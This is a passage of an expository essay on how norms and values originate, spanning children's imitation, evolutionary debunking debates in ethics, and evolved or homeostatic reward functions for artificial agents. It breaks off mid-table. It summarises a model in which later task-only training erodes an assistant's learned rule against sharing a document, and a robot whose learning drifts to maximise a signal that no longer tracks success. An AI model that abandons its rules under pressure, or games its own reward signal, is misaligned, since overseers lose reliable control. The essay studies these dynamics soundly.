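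Children sometimes infer a norm that nobody has taught them. Marco Schmidt and colleagues (2016) had three-year-olds watch an adult do something once with odd objects from a bag, without any sign that it was a game or a lesson. Many of the children still objected when a puppet handled the objects differently. This result is evidence for an inherited readiness to find norms, because the children had little to learn from. Heyes could reply that three years of being corrected had already taught them that there is usually a right way to do what adults do.

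Children also copy steps that achieve nothing. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) showed chimpanzees and young children how to get a reward out of a box. One step, poking a stick into a hole at the top, had no effect. When the box was opaque, both species copied this step. When it was transparent and they could see that the stick touched nothing useful, the chimpanzees tended to skip the step, but the children still copied it.

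Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil (2007) found that children copied an adult's useless steps even after being told to leave out anything silly. They concluded that children automatically take an adult's deliberate actions to be causally necessary. Ben Kenward (2012) found evidence that children instead treat the useless step as a norm. Preschoolers protested when a puppet left it out, often by saying what one should do. A child who merely thought the step was necessary might instead warn the puppet that it would fail.

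Copying of this kind also varies between societies. Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett (2015) found that the children of Aka foragers in the Congo Basin did much less of it than the children of neighbouring Ngandu farmers. This suggests that upbringing strongly affects how strictly children copy, though an inherited mechanism could also respond to how adults in each group teach.

### Preferences or roles for machines

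Designers of artificial agents often try to make them satisfy people's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is the wrong target. People construct many preferences on the spot from their values and norms, so a record of what they choose leaves out why they chose it. Some values may be impossible to compare on a single scale. People also disagree, and adding up their preferences does not settle what each person can reasonably demand of the others.

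Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet the normative standards that suit its social role, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. Suppose a student asks an AI tutor to write her essay. Writing it would satisfy her preference but violate a standard for tutors, who are supposed to help students learn. The same request might be acceptable if she made it to a ghostwriter.

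Some utility function will still fit the tutor's behaviour, for example one with a large penalty for writing essays. But like the made-up reward for the pebble-dropping crow, such a function reveals little about how the tutor works. If a designer builds in a finite penalty, the tutor will write an essay whenever other rewards outweigh that penalty.

The need for agreement is a more serious difficulty. People who disagree about what they want from a tutor may disagree as much about what tutors ought to do, and someone has to decide whose agreement counts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely on the hope that people with different values can still accept common terms, as they do with many professional codes. Existing roles can also be unjust, so a system that learned its standards from them could learn bad ones. The role of a servant, for example, once included putting up with insults.

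### Splitting eighty to twenty

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines how a machine might acquire a rule of conduct and then lose it. The model describes a *lineage*, a population of copies of one agent. In each generation, every copy either completes its assigned task or follows a rule that conflicts with the task. For example, an assistant might send a requested document or follow a rule to withhold it. The environment then rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves *m* copies in the next generation, and the others leave none.

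Suppose that the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and conduct in 20%. If a share *f* of the lineage does the task, the lineage grows by a factor of *mf* when the task pays and *m*(1 − *f*) when conduct pays. Its long-run growth rate is

0.8 × ln(mf) + 0.2 × ln(m(1 − f))

The slope of this expression is 0.8/f − 0.2/(1 − f), which is zero when *f* is 0.8. The lineage therefore grows fastest if 80% of its copies do the task and 20% follow the rule. Each copy in this mixture succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, although a copy that always did the task would succeed 80% of the time.

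Five typical generations, four that reward the task and one that rewards conduct, show why the mixture wins. In the table, *m* is 2.

| Share doing the task | A copy's chance of success | Size of lineage after five generations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 times the original |
| 80% | 68% | 2.6 times |
| 95% | 77% | 1.3 times |
| 100% | 80% | extinct |

The result depends on the copies sharing the same risk. If each copy faced its own independent draw, the lineage would do best by always doing the task. If the draw were common to all copies in half of the generations, the best share would be 88%.

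In some real situations, people may never reward the task. The best share is then zero, so in this model a strict rule is the extreme case of a trade-off. Brennan and colleagues compare several ways an agent might reach the right share in each situation.

An agent with *fixed weights* compares the importance of the task with the importance of the rule. Brennan and colleagues simulated 144 situations and found the weights that lost the least growth. Even with these weights, in situations where the rule mattered a great deal and people never rewarded breaking it, the agent became more likely than not to break it once the task was important enough. If a request is urgent enough, an assistant of this kind will send a document that it should never share.

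A *learned* trade-off has no such price, because the agent counts how often people have rewarded each action in a situation and ignores how much is at stake. If people have rewarded the task *k* times in *n* encounters, the agent does the task with probability

(1 + k) ÷ (2 + n)

After 100 encounters in which people always rewarded withholding the document, this is 1/102, or about 1%. Brennan and colleagues call learning from human rewards *socialization*.

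Later training that rewards only completed tasks can undo socialization. After 100 such encounters, the probability of sending the document is back to one half, but a first violation is more likely than not within 12. Ten times as much socialization delays the reversal about tenfold, but the first violation only about threefold. If the agent forgets, so that each encounter moves it a tenth of the way towards the latest result, seven encounters are enough to reverse any amount of socialization.

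A *prohibition* removes the forbidden action, so later training cannot bring it back. The prohibition fails if the designer was wrong to forbid the action. Suppose people want the assistant to send the document in 5% of cases. A lineage that never sends it dies out the first time they want it sent, after 20 encounters on average.

As a compromise, a designer might let the agent learn but start it out as if it had already seen people reward withholding the document 10,000 times. Over 139 encounters, if people never reward sending the document, a single copy observed at each encounter commits 0.014 violations on average, compared with 4.5 without this head start. But if people reward sending it 5% of the time, a group of 100 such agents has a 0.1% chance of surviving those encounters, compared with 92% without the head start. The compromise is therefore almost as dangerous as a prohibition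 when the designer is wrong. It is also insufficient when a single violation would shut down every copy, because an agent that can still learn will eventually commit one.

Brennan and colleagues tested the learned trade-off in small neural networks. A network that learned to predict which action people would reward, and kept rehearsing its whole history, came close to the human frequencies. Under training that rewarded only the task, it broke strict rules 12% of the time after about 21 encounters per situation. Networks that learned only from the newest example broke them more than 97% of the time after three or four. Networks that learned to repeat their own rewarded actions did not match the human frequencies at all, and came to choose the same action almost every time in a given situation.

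These conclusions depend on harsh selection. If copies that refuse a rewarded task can still leave some descendants, a lineage may do best by always following a rule that people occasionally want broken. An agent could then follow the rule strictly while its estimate of how often people reward breaking it stays below a threshold, and start to relax the rule above that threshold. This is closer to how a sensible person holds a standard than either a fixed prohibition or a 1% chance of breaking the rule at random.

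The model still describes conduct without judgement. A copy that sends the forbidden document has no way to recognise the violation, so in Frankfurt's terms it resembles the wanton addict. Its rules are also only as good as the rewards, and Brennan and colleagues accept that an environment can socialise an agent into bad conduct as easily as good. The agent can only send the document or withhold it, whereas a human assistant who was unsure would ask, and a standard for the role could require the agent to do the same.

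## Whether an evolved origin discredits a value

Most parents think that they owe more to their own children than to other people's, and biologists can explain why. Suppose that a rare gene makes a parent help her child at some cost to herself. The child has one chance in two of having inherited the gene. By a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in the 1960s, the gene spreads if

½ × benefit to the child > cost to the parent

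where both sides count expected offspring. A stranger's child probably does not carry the gene, so a gene for helping strangers' children at the same cost would tend to disappear.

This explanation would hold whether or not parents really owe more to their own children. A parent who learns of it might therefore wonder why she should keep trusting her conviction that she does.

### Explaining a conviction and justifying it

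Explaining a conviction means identifying what caused someone to hold it, while justifying it means giving reasons for thinking it right. A girl may believe that seven eights are 56 because her teacher made the class chant it, but she can justify the belief by adding up seven eights. Similarly, a mother can justify her conviction that she should care for her children by saying that she brought them into the world and that they depend on her. These are still reasons even if natural selection made her likely to accept them.

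Still, learning what caused a belief can leave someone without a justification for it. Katia Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* describes a hypnotist who makes someone believe that Rutherford Hayes was the twentieth American president, when he was actually the nineteenth. Once the victim learns about the hypnosis, he has no reason to keep the belief, because hypnotists do not usually care about historical accuracy. A belief's origin therefore counts against it only if there is reason to think that beliefs with that kind of origin are unreliable.

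### Street's dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that natural selection is unreliable in this way if *realism* about value is true. Realists hold that some truths about value do not depend on anyone's attitudes. On this view, parents could owe special care to their children even if nobody would think so after any amount of reflection. The argument runs as follows:

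1. Natural selection has greatly influenced people's evaluative attitudes.
2. A realist must either deny or accept that this influence is related to the independent truths about value.
3. If there is no relation, people's evaluative judgements are probably mostly wrong, and could be right only by coincidence.
4. If there is a relation, it must be that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp these truths, and this is a poor scientific hypothesis.
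5. Realism therefore has no acceptable account of how selection and value are related, and we should give it up.

To support the first premise, Street points to judgements that people could make but rarely do, for example that they owe more to strangers' children than to their own. In her account, people inherit simple tendencies rather than moral principles. Selection shaped these tendencies, which are like the pull a bird feels towards feeding its chicks, and they influenced what people concluded once they could reason in language. If people had evolved more like lions, men might feel that the situation called for killing another male's offspring, and the mothers might not hold it against them. Street admits that the details are speculative, but the outline is fairly secure for parental care, which people share with many other animals.

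Street compares a realist who denies any relation between natural selection and evaluative truth to someone who sets out for Bermuda but lets the wind and tides steer the boat, and so would arrive only by luck. People can reflect on their values and change them, but Street argues that this doesn't solve the problem if selection has distorted most of our evaluative judgements, because reflection only tests some of those judgements against others. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, likewise argues that moral reflection is not independent of evolution.

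This reply is strongest where the errors would share a source. When a mother checks her conviction about her children against her feelings about loyalty and family, those feelings may share the conviction's error and so fail to reveal it. The reply is weaker where reflection brings in new facts, such as how much distant children suffer, although she still needs evaluative judgement to decide what those facts mean for her.

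A realist who accepts that evolution and truths about value are related has to explain why grasping those truths helped our ancestors. Street compares this *tracking account* with a simpler one, the *adaptive link account*. Parents who judged that they should feed a hungry child did so, and therefore left more descendants. The judgement linked a circumstance to a useful response, much as a reflex makes a hand pull away from a hot surface. On this account the judgement is control information, and it could guide behaviour without describing any moral fact.

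The tracking account adds that parents really have the duty and that noticing it helped them reproduce. Street objects that this addition is unnecessary and obscure. An animal that fails to notice a predator may get eaten, but it is hard to see how failing to notice a moral truth would harm it. The tracking account also explains less. People tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. The adaptive link account can explain this in the same way as parental care, but the tracking account cannot if the tendency is a moral mistake.

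These are good scientific reasons to prefer the adaptive link account. A realist could still suggest that people grasp moral truths as a by-product of other abilities, as they do astrophysics. Street answers that such a specialised ability is no more likely to arise by accident than an eye. She adds that astrophysics extends older abilities to find out about physical surroundings. The realist would therefore have to identify an older ability that was already related to value.

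### Survival as the link

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, agrees that realists must explain why people's beliefs about value match the independent truths. His explanation is what philosophers call a *pre-established harmony*, after Leibniz's comparison of mind and body to two clocks that agree because their maker set them to the same time. He proposes that selection pushes people towards attitudes that promote survival or reproductive success, which is at least somewhat good. People therefore tend to value things that are somewhat good, although selection never had to detect goodness. If this is right, the fourth premise is false, because selection and value can be related without selection tracking value.

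The explanation supports the belief that parents have reason to keep their children alive, but it gives less support to the belief that they owe more to their own children than to other children. Suppose a father in a flood can reach either his own child or two children he doesn't know. If only survival counted, he should save the two, but selection would favor saving his own. Enoch claims only that survival is somewhat good, so he can add that other things matter, such as the bond between parent and child. But he would then have to explain why people are right about those things.

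Critics also object that people would believe survival was good whether or not it was. Horn argues in *Evolution and the Epistemological Challenge to Moral Realism* that evolution has already undermined the premises that such replies rely on. Vavova's later paper, *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, compares someone who replies this way to a patient who is told by an optometrist that her colour vision may be faulty, and answers that a chair is blue and looks blue to her.

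Enoch's defenders can point out that biologists also rely on their eyes when they explain why eyes are reliable. But the lion-like people could give the same kind of explanation, starting from the premise that it is good for a male to outbreed his rivals and concluding that selection had led them to the truth about killing the rivals' young. Enoch's explanation shows how realists *could* be right about value without a coincidence, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to start from his premise or from that of the lion-like people.

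### Morality as what a society needs

In *Morality in a Natural World*, Copp defends a form of moral realism in which moral truths are less remote. His *society-centred theory* holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if it breaks the moral code that would best help the society meet its needs, such as continuing to exist and keeping the peace among its members. Tendencies to look after children and return favours help societies meet these needs, so moral beliefs based on them would often be roughly true, even though evolution did not select for such codes.

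The theory supports the conviction about one's own children better than Enoch's premise does. If nobody in particular is responsible for a child, the child may go hungry, so a code that makes parents responsible for their own children probably serves most societies well. The duty would change in a society that fared better when it raised its children in common.

Sterelny and Fraser (2017) take a related approach, treating moral facts as facts about cooperation and the practices that support it. This gives the tracking account a mechanism, because people who misjudge what keeps cooperation going may lose the partners they depend on. Sterelny and Fraser claim to vindicate moral thinking only in part, since selection for getting these facts right is only part of its history.

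Street responds to theories of this type by asking how anyone knows that wrongness consists in breaking such a code and not, for example, in reducing total happiness. Philosophers choose between these proposals partly by how well they fit existing moral convictions, which selection has shaped. A realist then faces the same dilemma in explaining how selection was related to the truth about which proposal is correct.

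In a 2008 reply to Copp, she concluded that his view was not realist in the sense her dilemma targets. A mother can accept that a code would serve her society's needs and still ask why she should follow it. *Varieties of Moral Naturalism* (Copp 2012) describes moral naturalism as the view that the authority of moral facts is one of their natural features. If he is right, selection poses little threat to the conviction about one's children. But the case for his theory depends on an account of that authority, which evolution does not supply.

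### Whether the argument needs the morality it attacks

Vavova thinks none of these theories is needed to defeat the evolutionary argument. She distinguishes two readings of it. On the first, people have no reason to trust their moral beliefs unless they can support them without assuming any moral beliefs. That standard would also rule out trusting beliefs about tables and tigers, as well as the biology the argument relies on, because nobody can show that the senses are reliable without using them.

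The argument might instead be meant as positive evidence that moral beliefs are mistaken. That requires the premise that true moral beliefs differ from those that helped people reproduce. We don't worry that selection has misled us about cliffs, because true beliefs about cliffs keep people alive. People think morality is different because they already hold moral views, for example that mistreating outsiders is wrong even if it once helped people reproduce.

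Vavova presents this as a dilemma for Street's side. If people may use moral beliefs to assess the argument, a mother may assume that her children's pain is bad and use beliefs like that one to correct any that seem biased. If they may not, they cannot rule out that morality requires exactly what selection favoured, so they have no evidence that their moral beliefs are mistaken.

A possible answer is that someone can recognise an unreliable method without knowing the right answer. A person who guesses the nineteenth president by drawing a name from a hat can tell that she has about a 2% chance of being right, even if she doesn't know who he was. Vavova replies that this person does know something relevant, which is that the draw has no connection with who was president. The critic of realism must likewise show that selection has no connection with moral truth.

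Street can do this by using a view many realists hold, that moral truths have no effects. If so, they cannot have influenced selection, whatever they are. This answer is better than the comparison with a hat, but it makes evolution much less important. The problem now comes from moral truths having no effects, so the argument would work as well with upbringing or brain chemistry in place of evolution. Street accepts that other causes could raise the same dilemma. The answer also does not rebut Enoch's reply, because he never claimed that moral truths influenced selection.

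Some philosophers use evolution against only part of morality. Peter Singer and Joshua Greene argue that certain intuitions deserve less trust because evolution produced them, but that this doesn't undermine impartial concern for everyone's welfare. On similar grounds, someone might reject the special duty to one's own children and keep an equal duty to all children. Kahane, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, argues that this selective use conflicts with Street's sweeping argument. If people arrive at impartial concern by extending an evolved concern for their relatives, that impartial concern also has a suspect origin.

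Vavova adds that a selective argument often works better without appealing to evolution. Employers rate applicants with stereotypically white names above those with stereotypically Black names when their CVs are otherwise identical. An employer who agrees that names are irrelevant already has reason to distrust those ratings, however the bias arose.

### Values that depend on the valuer

Street concludes that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things, not that parents owe their children nothing. On one version of this view, a person has a reason to do something if she would still judge that she has it in *reflective equilibrium*, the state in which her evaluative judgements fit together and fit the facts. Selection shaped the attitudes she starts from, but it could not have led them away from independent truths about value, because on this view there are none. A person can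 still be wrong about value. For example, a father who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken if he would give up that judgement in reflective equilibrium.

Pain looks like a counterexample, because it seems bad whatever anyone thinks. Street asks what makes a sensation a pain. If a sensation is a pain only when the creature feels some push to be rid of it, then its badness depends on that attitude. If pain doesn't require such a push, a drug might make a patient enjoy the pain of his broken leg. He should still let the leg heal so that he can walk, but it is hard to believe that the sensation itself gives him a reason to stop it. A realist can reply that pain's badness may depend on dislike without depending on any *judgement* about what is bad. This is a reasonable defence of realism about pain, but it gives little support to realism about a duty to one's children, which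 is not a sensation.

Street's view implies that a father who would care nothing for his children even in reflective equilibrium has no reason to feed them, unless something else he cares about depends on them. Other people can condemn him by their own standards, but on this view they would be wrong to say that he has overlooked a reason. Many people will find this less believable than any premise of Street's argument, and a realist may fairly treat it as evidence that one of the premises is false.

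### Siding against one's genes

The psychologist Keith Stanovich focused more on whose interests evolved values serve than on whether they are true. In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), he used Dennett's thought experiment about someone who wants to spend centuries in cold storage and builds a robot to protect the capsule. The builder cannot foresee what will happen, so the robot must be able to form its own goals, which may come to conflict with protecting the capsule. Although genes, unlike the builder, have no desires, Stanovich argued that people stand in a similar relation to their genes as the robot does to its builder.

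He distinguished fast, automatic responses, which mostly serve goals that once promoted reproduction, from slower analytic thinking, which can pursue a person's wider aims. When the two conflict, he argued, people should side with the goals they hold on reflection. People already do this when they use contraception.

Suppose a man feels less tenderness for his stepson than for his daughter. Hamilton's rule may help explain the difference in feeling, but it gives him no reason to act on that difference, and he may decide to treat the children alike. A mother may decide, after reflection, to keep favouring her own children. Her decision would serve her genes, but that alone is no reason to reverse it.

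The stepfather's standard of fairness also has an origin. He may have an inherited readiness to adopt norms, and he probably learned this one from other people. Stanovich accepted that culture is no safer a source than genes, since an idea, such as a creed that forbids doubt, can spread because it is good at spreading rather than because it benefits the people who hold it. He borrowed the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who rebuild their ship at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others. Similarly, people can examine any of their standards, but not all of them at once.

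Whether that is good enough depends on the purpose of the review. If the stepfather wants to discover a moral truth independent of all attitudes, Street's worry applies, because the standards he uses to check his values may all be distorted in the same way. If he wants to live by goals he would keep after examining them, he doesn't need a standard free of influence from evolution or upbringing. Learning where a standard came from can still change his mind about it, for example if he finds that his parents taught it to him for their own convenience.

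Stanovich's advice therefore fits well with Street's view of value, but it does not guarantee that a person's considered goals will be better for him than his evolved ones. Someone with anorexia may endorse the goal of being thin after long thought and regard hunger as an intrusion. Yet acting on hunger is better for this person than pursuing thinness, even though hunger is only an evolved proxy for fitness.

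## Evolving the goals of artificial agents

Engineers can simulate evolution on a small scale to see which goals it favours, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of parental care to see what else parents might have come to want. The usual design has two nested loops. The outer loop represents evolution and varies the reward function. The inner loop is the lifetime of one agent, which learns to get as much reward as it can. When the lifetime ends, the outer loop keeps or discards the reward function according to the agent's fitness, a score that the agent never sees.

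*Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes an early system of this kind. Its simulated creatures lived among plants they could eat and carnivores that preyed on them. Each creature inherited two small neural networks. One rated the creature's current situation as good or bad and did not change during its life. The other chose the creature's actions, and its inherited weights changed as the creature learned. If an action led to a situation with a higher rating, the creature became more likely to repeat it. Creatures that ate enough had offspring and the rest died out, so selection did not require an explicit fitness formula.

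Populations that could both learn and evolve tended to last longer than those that could only evolve. But some creatures inherited a strong tendency to flee from carnivores along with ratings that would have led them to learn the wrong response. Ackley and Littman suggested that the first trait shielded the second from selection, because a creature that already flees does not need to learn to. A population can therefore do well while its members inherit a bad standard of what is good for them, as long as they rarely have to rely on it.

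### The best reward for a given learner

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), defined what the outer loop is looking for. If *h* is the history of one lifetime and F(h) is its fitness, the *optimal reward function* is

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)] when the agent learns from r

where E stands for the average over the environments the agent might be born into and over the chance events of its life.

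One of the reward functions available to the search rewards only fitness, for example by giving one unit for each child born and nothing for anything else. The optimal reward function can't do worse than this one, since the search could always have chosen it. It does better whenever some other reward would lead the agent to learn something more useful. The optimal reward function also depends on the agent, so an agent that learns faster or lives longer may have a different one in the same world. Economists who treat evolution as a principal and the animal as its agent reach a similar conclusion, but Singh and colleagues could simulate the agents' lives and count their meals.

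### Opening boxes before there is any food

One of their experiments used a 6 by 6 grid, divided by barriers into four areas. Two of the grid's four corners each held a box. The boxes' positions were fixed for an agent's whole life but differed from one agent to the next. The agent could move, open a box or eat. Once opened, a box was half-open for one step and then fully open, when the prey inside escaped, so the agent had to eat on the step right after opening it. An open box had a one in ten chance of closing at each step, and a closed box held food again. Fitness was the number of meals.

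In the more revealing version of the experiment, the agent lived for 20,000 steps, and the boxes held no food for the first 10,000. Singh and colleagues tried about 54,000 reward functions. Each assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes, regardless of the agent's location. The table compares the best function overall with the best one that rewarded only food.

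| State of the agent and the boxes | Best reward function | Best reward for food alone |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, a box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The best reward function rewards opening boxes only in a relative sense, because a hungry agent receives −0.01 on the step when a box is half-open and −0.05 on other steps. When the boxes held food throughout the agent's life, the best reward function instead gave a hungry agent a positive reward of either 0.1 or 0.2 for a half-open box.

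Rewarding food alone works less well because the agent learns nothing about boxes until food appears. For the first 10,000 steps, it receives −0.01 whether it opens a box or stands in an empty corner. The agent with the best reward function spends those steps learning to reach and open its boxes, so once food appears it only has to learn to eat it.

The best reward function also gives more reward for eating when both boxes are open. An agent that learns from it runs back and forth between the boxes and eats from each. An open box takes ten steps to close on average, and the trip between the boxes usually takes fewer, so the agent gets more food this way than by waiting for one box to close. Agents that learned from the best reward function based on food alone mostly waited beside one box. Agents that learned from some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but did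 not stop to eat.

The small negative rewards for hunger have a different purpose, which is to make the agent explore. The agent's estimates of future reward start close to zero. The estimate for an action tried while hungry soon falls below zero, so untried actions look better. Agents that got zero instead of the negative rewards, and were rewarded only for food, did much worse.

These advantages depend on the agent's limits. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple reward for food would suffice for an agent that lived long enough in an unchanging world and had a learning method guaranteed to find the best policy. Engineers often help a slow learner with temporary bonuses, called *shaping rewards*, which leave the best policy unchanged and lose their influence as the agent learns. A shaping reward for opening boxes might have lost its influence before any food was available.

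In this agent, opening boxes is an evolved proxy whose history is completely known. The search could have chosen a reward for food alone, but it discarded every such reward it tried. A crow that copies recent events into desires might get the same practice without any reward, but the boxes agent depends on its reward function to keep opening boxes. If the food never came, it would go on opening empty boxes for the rest of its life. Its goal would be to open boxes under a behavioural theory, but could be food under a historical one, since the search kept the reward for opening boxes because it led to meals.

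### A worm that the agent cannot see

In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues placed a worm at the end of one of three short corridors. The agent could see the worm only when they were on the same square. When the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent planned its moves with a model of the world that it built from experience, but the model relied on the false assumption that the agent's current observations contained everything relevant. It therefore predicted worms where the agent had found them before, even in a corridor that the agent had just emptied.

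With a reward for eating alone, the agent got stuck and ate about 1 worm in 10,000 steps. An agent that moved at random ate about 61. The best reward function that the search found brought the number up to 409. It was

reward = 0.147 × (1 if the agent has just eaten) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where *c* is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. An action that it had not taken there for 100 steps earned it 0.98, more than six times the reward for having eaten. Someone who read only the reward function might conclude that the agent cared about variety and hardly at all about worms. Yet this taste for variety was what fed it, because it kept sending the agent back to corridors it had neglected.

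Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp line between wanting something for its own sake, such as play, and wanting an external reward, such as food. Both kinds of reward are in an agent from the start because they helped its fitness, though they differ in how directly they help. Even sex helps indirectly, by making offspring more likely. The researchers put the taste for variety, the term with *c*, into the formula themselves because they expected it to help, and the search only set the two weights.

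Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, gave the search more freedom by evolving small programs that computed the reward. The agent lived on a similar grid, with food in one corner and water in another, and could not eat while thirsty. Given only the agent's hunger and thirst as inputs, the evolved programs produced fitter agents than an earlier exhaustive search had. Adding the agent's position as an input helped slightly. Adding up to four random inputs slowed the search only a little, so evolution could select which inputs to use in the reward and which to ignore. These were early results from one very small world.

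### Selection without a score

In these experiments, the researchers wrote the fitness score themselves. To avoid this, Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, simulated creatures that only had to eat, breed and avoid starving. Each creature inherits from its mother weights that determine how rewarding it finds food, reproduction and other things. It also inherits an expectation of how much of each reward it should have collected by a given age. A mother passes on a higher weight for a reward if she has collected more of it than expected, and a lower weight if she has collected less. So, unlike finches, these creatures pass on some of what they have learned.

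Bailey tested the design with coins, which were useless to the creatures but at first as rewarding as a unit of food. The supply then rose from 10 coins every ten seconds to more than 100, enough that collecting them took up time the creatures needed for eating and breeding. Populations that could update their rewards stopped collecting coins, probably because the creatures that survived to breed had often wasted less time on them. These creatures had collected fewer coins than expected for the conditions, so they passed on a weaker taste for coins.

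Bailey did not give these creatures survival as an explicit goal, but did choose their starting rewards by trial and error so that the first populations would last. The penalty for pain also stayed fixed, as a reference point for the other rewards. The experiment therefore shows evolution revising existing goals, which is easier than creating them from nothing.

### A signal that lost its meaning

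All these designs give the agent a separate source of reward, and the part that learns treats that reward as given. In *"Value Signals" and Adaptation*, Rohde and Di Paolo doubt that animals work this way. They question a theory in neuroscience and robotics that the brain contains a "value system", a part that evaluates how well the animal is doing and guides its learning accordingly.

One study evolved a simulated robot with two wheels and two light sensors, each of which detected only whether there was light on its side. Evolution selected for driving towards lights and for producing a signal that tracked how close the robot was to them. In the robot the study analysed, the signal was about 0.8 when only the left sensor detected light, about 0.5 when both did, and close to 0 otherwise. The signal followed the robot's distance from the light remarkably well, even though the rule looks senseless,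 since light on the left is no better than light on the right.

This is because of how the robot moved. It turned right until its left sensor detected the light, then drove towards the light, which passed in and out of the right sensor's range. It then circled the light anticlockwise, so detecting light with only the left sensor meant that the robot had arrived.

Rohde and Di Paolo then used the signal to guide learning. They made small changes to the connections between the robot's sensors and its wheels, and kept the changes that raised the signal. The robot soon stopped approaching lights, and after 50 rounds it was avoiding them. It could get a high signal just by keeping the light on its left, which no longer meant success once its way of driving had changed. They call this *semantic drift*.

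They conclude that a value system faces a dilemma. If its signal depends on how the animal behaves, learning will change the behaviour and spoil the signal. If it does not, the system must apply fixed criteria, which cannot suit situations the animal's ancestors never met.

The experiment supports the first half of this dilemma less strongly than it seems to, because evolution had selected the signal for accuracy in robots that were not using it to learn. In Singh and colleagues' design, the outer loop measures fitness after the agent has learned from its reward, so selection would remove a signal that taught the agent behaviour that lowers its fitness. The second half is harder to answer, because an agent can learn that new things lead to old rewards, as people do with money, but its basic criteria remain the ones selection gave it.

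The robot also shows how a search for rewards in a brain could go wrong. A neuroscientist who recorded its signal would have found an excellent measure of success, but the signal originally had no effect on the robot's behavior. In some later robots, the same cell did help to steer, but only by passing on an inverted copy of the signal from the right sensor.

### Needs as distances from a set point

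The boxes agent was hungry or not hungry, with nothing in between. Animals have needs that vary in strength. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive rewards from such needs. They assume that the body has a *set point* for each quantity it regulates, such as water, glucose or temperature. The animal's *drive* is its overall distance from these set points,

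D = (sum over all needs of |set point − present level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

and the reward from an outcome is the fall in drive that it causes:

reward = D before − D after

The numbers *m* and *n* determine how quickly drive grows as the body moves away from its set points. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, a bird whose only need is water has a drive equal to the square of its water shortage. The table shows the reward the bird gets from a drink that supplies one unit of water.

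| Shortage before the drink | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The same drink is worth less as thirst declines, and becomes a punishment once the bird has had enough. Other needs also reduce its value. If the bird with a water shortage of 3 is also 2 units short of food, the drink lowers its drive from √(81 + 16) to √(16 + 16), or from about 9.85 to 5.66, so the reward is about 4.2 instead of 5. This matches experiments in which one strong need makes animals less interested in satisfying another, as when hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

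Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that seeks such rewards will also keep its body stable, provided that it counts later rewards for less. The reason is easy to see if time passes in steps. Suppose that each step's delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number below 1. Adding up the falls in drive gives

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start. The animal cannot change D₀, so the only way to get more reward is to reduce the later drives. If γ were exactly 1, only the first and last levels of drive would count. A bird that went thirsty all day and drank at dusk would then earn as much as one that drank at dawn and stayed comfortable.

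The theory also explains why animals sometimes act before a need arises. In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day they got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent with Keramati and Gutkin's reward learned the same response, because warming up early kept it closer to its set point over the following hours.

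An animal must estimate what a drink will do for it before its body has absorbed the water. Keramati and Gutkin propose that it judges by taste and other sensations in the mouth. Thirsty animals learned to work for water they could drink, but not for water that went straight into their stomachs. On this account, an animal that likes saccharin is overestimating how much the sweet taste will reduce its hunger. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* later applied the theory to salt, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applied it to feeding over longer periods.

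Keramati and Gutkin suggest treating the set points, along with *m* and *n*, as parameters that evolution adjusts. In a machine, either an engineer must supply the set points or an outer loop must find them.

### Searching for useful drives

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) used an outer loop to search over drives of this kind. The agents lived in small grid worlds of rooms, keys and doors, and had four needs: to see new views, to pick things up, to drop them, and to open or close doors and boxes. Each need ranged from 0 to 1 and started at 0.5. Each had three parameters, so the search covered twelve in total: the need's weight in the total drive, how far a relevant event reduced it, and how fast it grew back. An agent's reward was the fall in its total drive plus any reward for completing the task.

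Metoyer chose 120 sets of numbers with an evolutionary method, which searches near earlier successes, and drew another 120 at random. Metoyer used each set to train agents on two tasks, three times per task, then used the best set from each search to train twenty new agents on each of the two tasks and on a third that neither search had used. In the third task, the agent had to open a side room's door to find a key, then use the key on a locked door. Metoyer published the tests and predictions before searching, which ruled out choosing the tests to suit the results.

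The table gives the success rate averaged over all of training and, in brackets, how many of the twenty runs solved the task.

| Source of the agent's reward | Unseen task | First training task | Second training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.004 (0) | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) |
| Task and a bonus for novelty | 0.064 (0) | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) |
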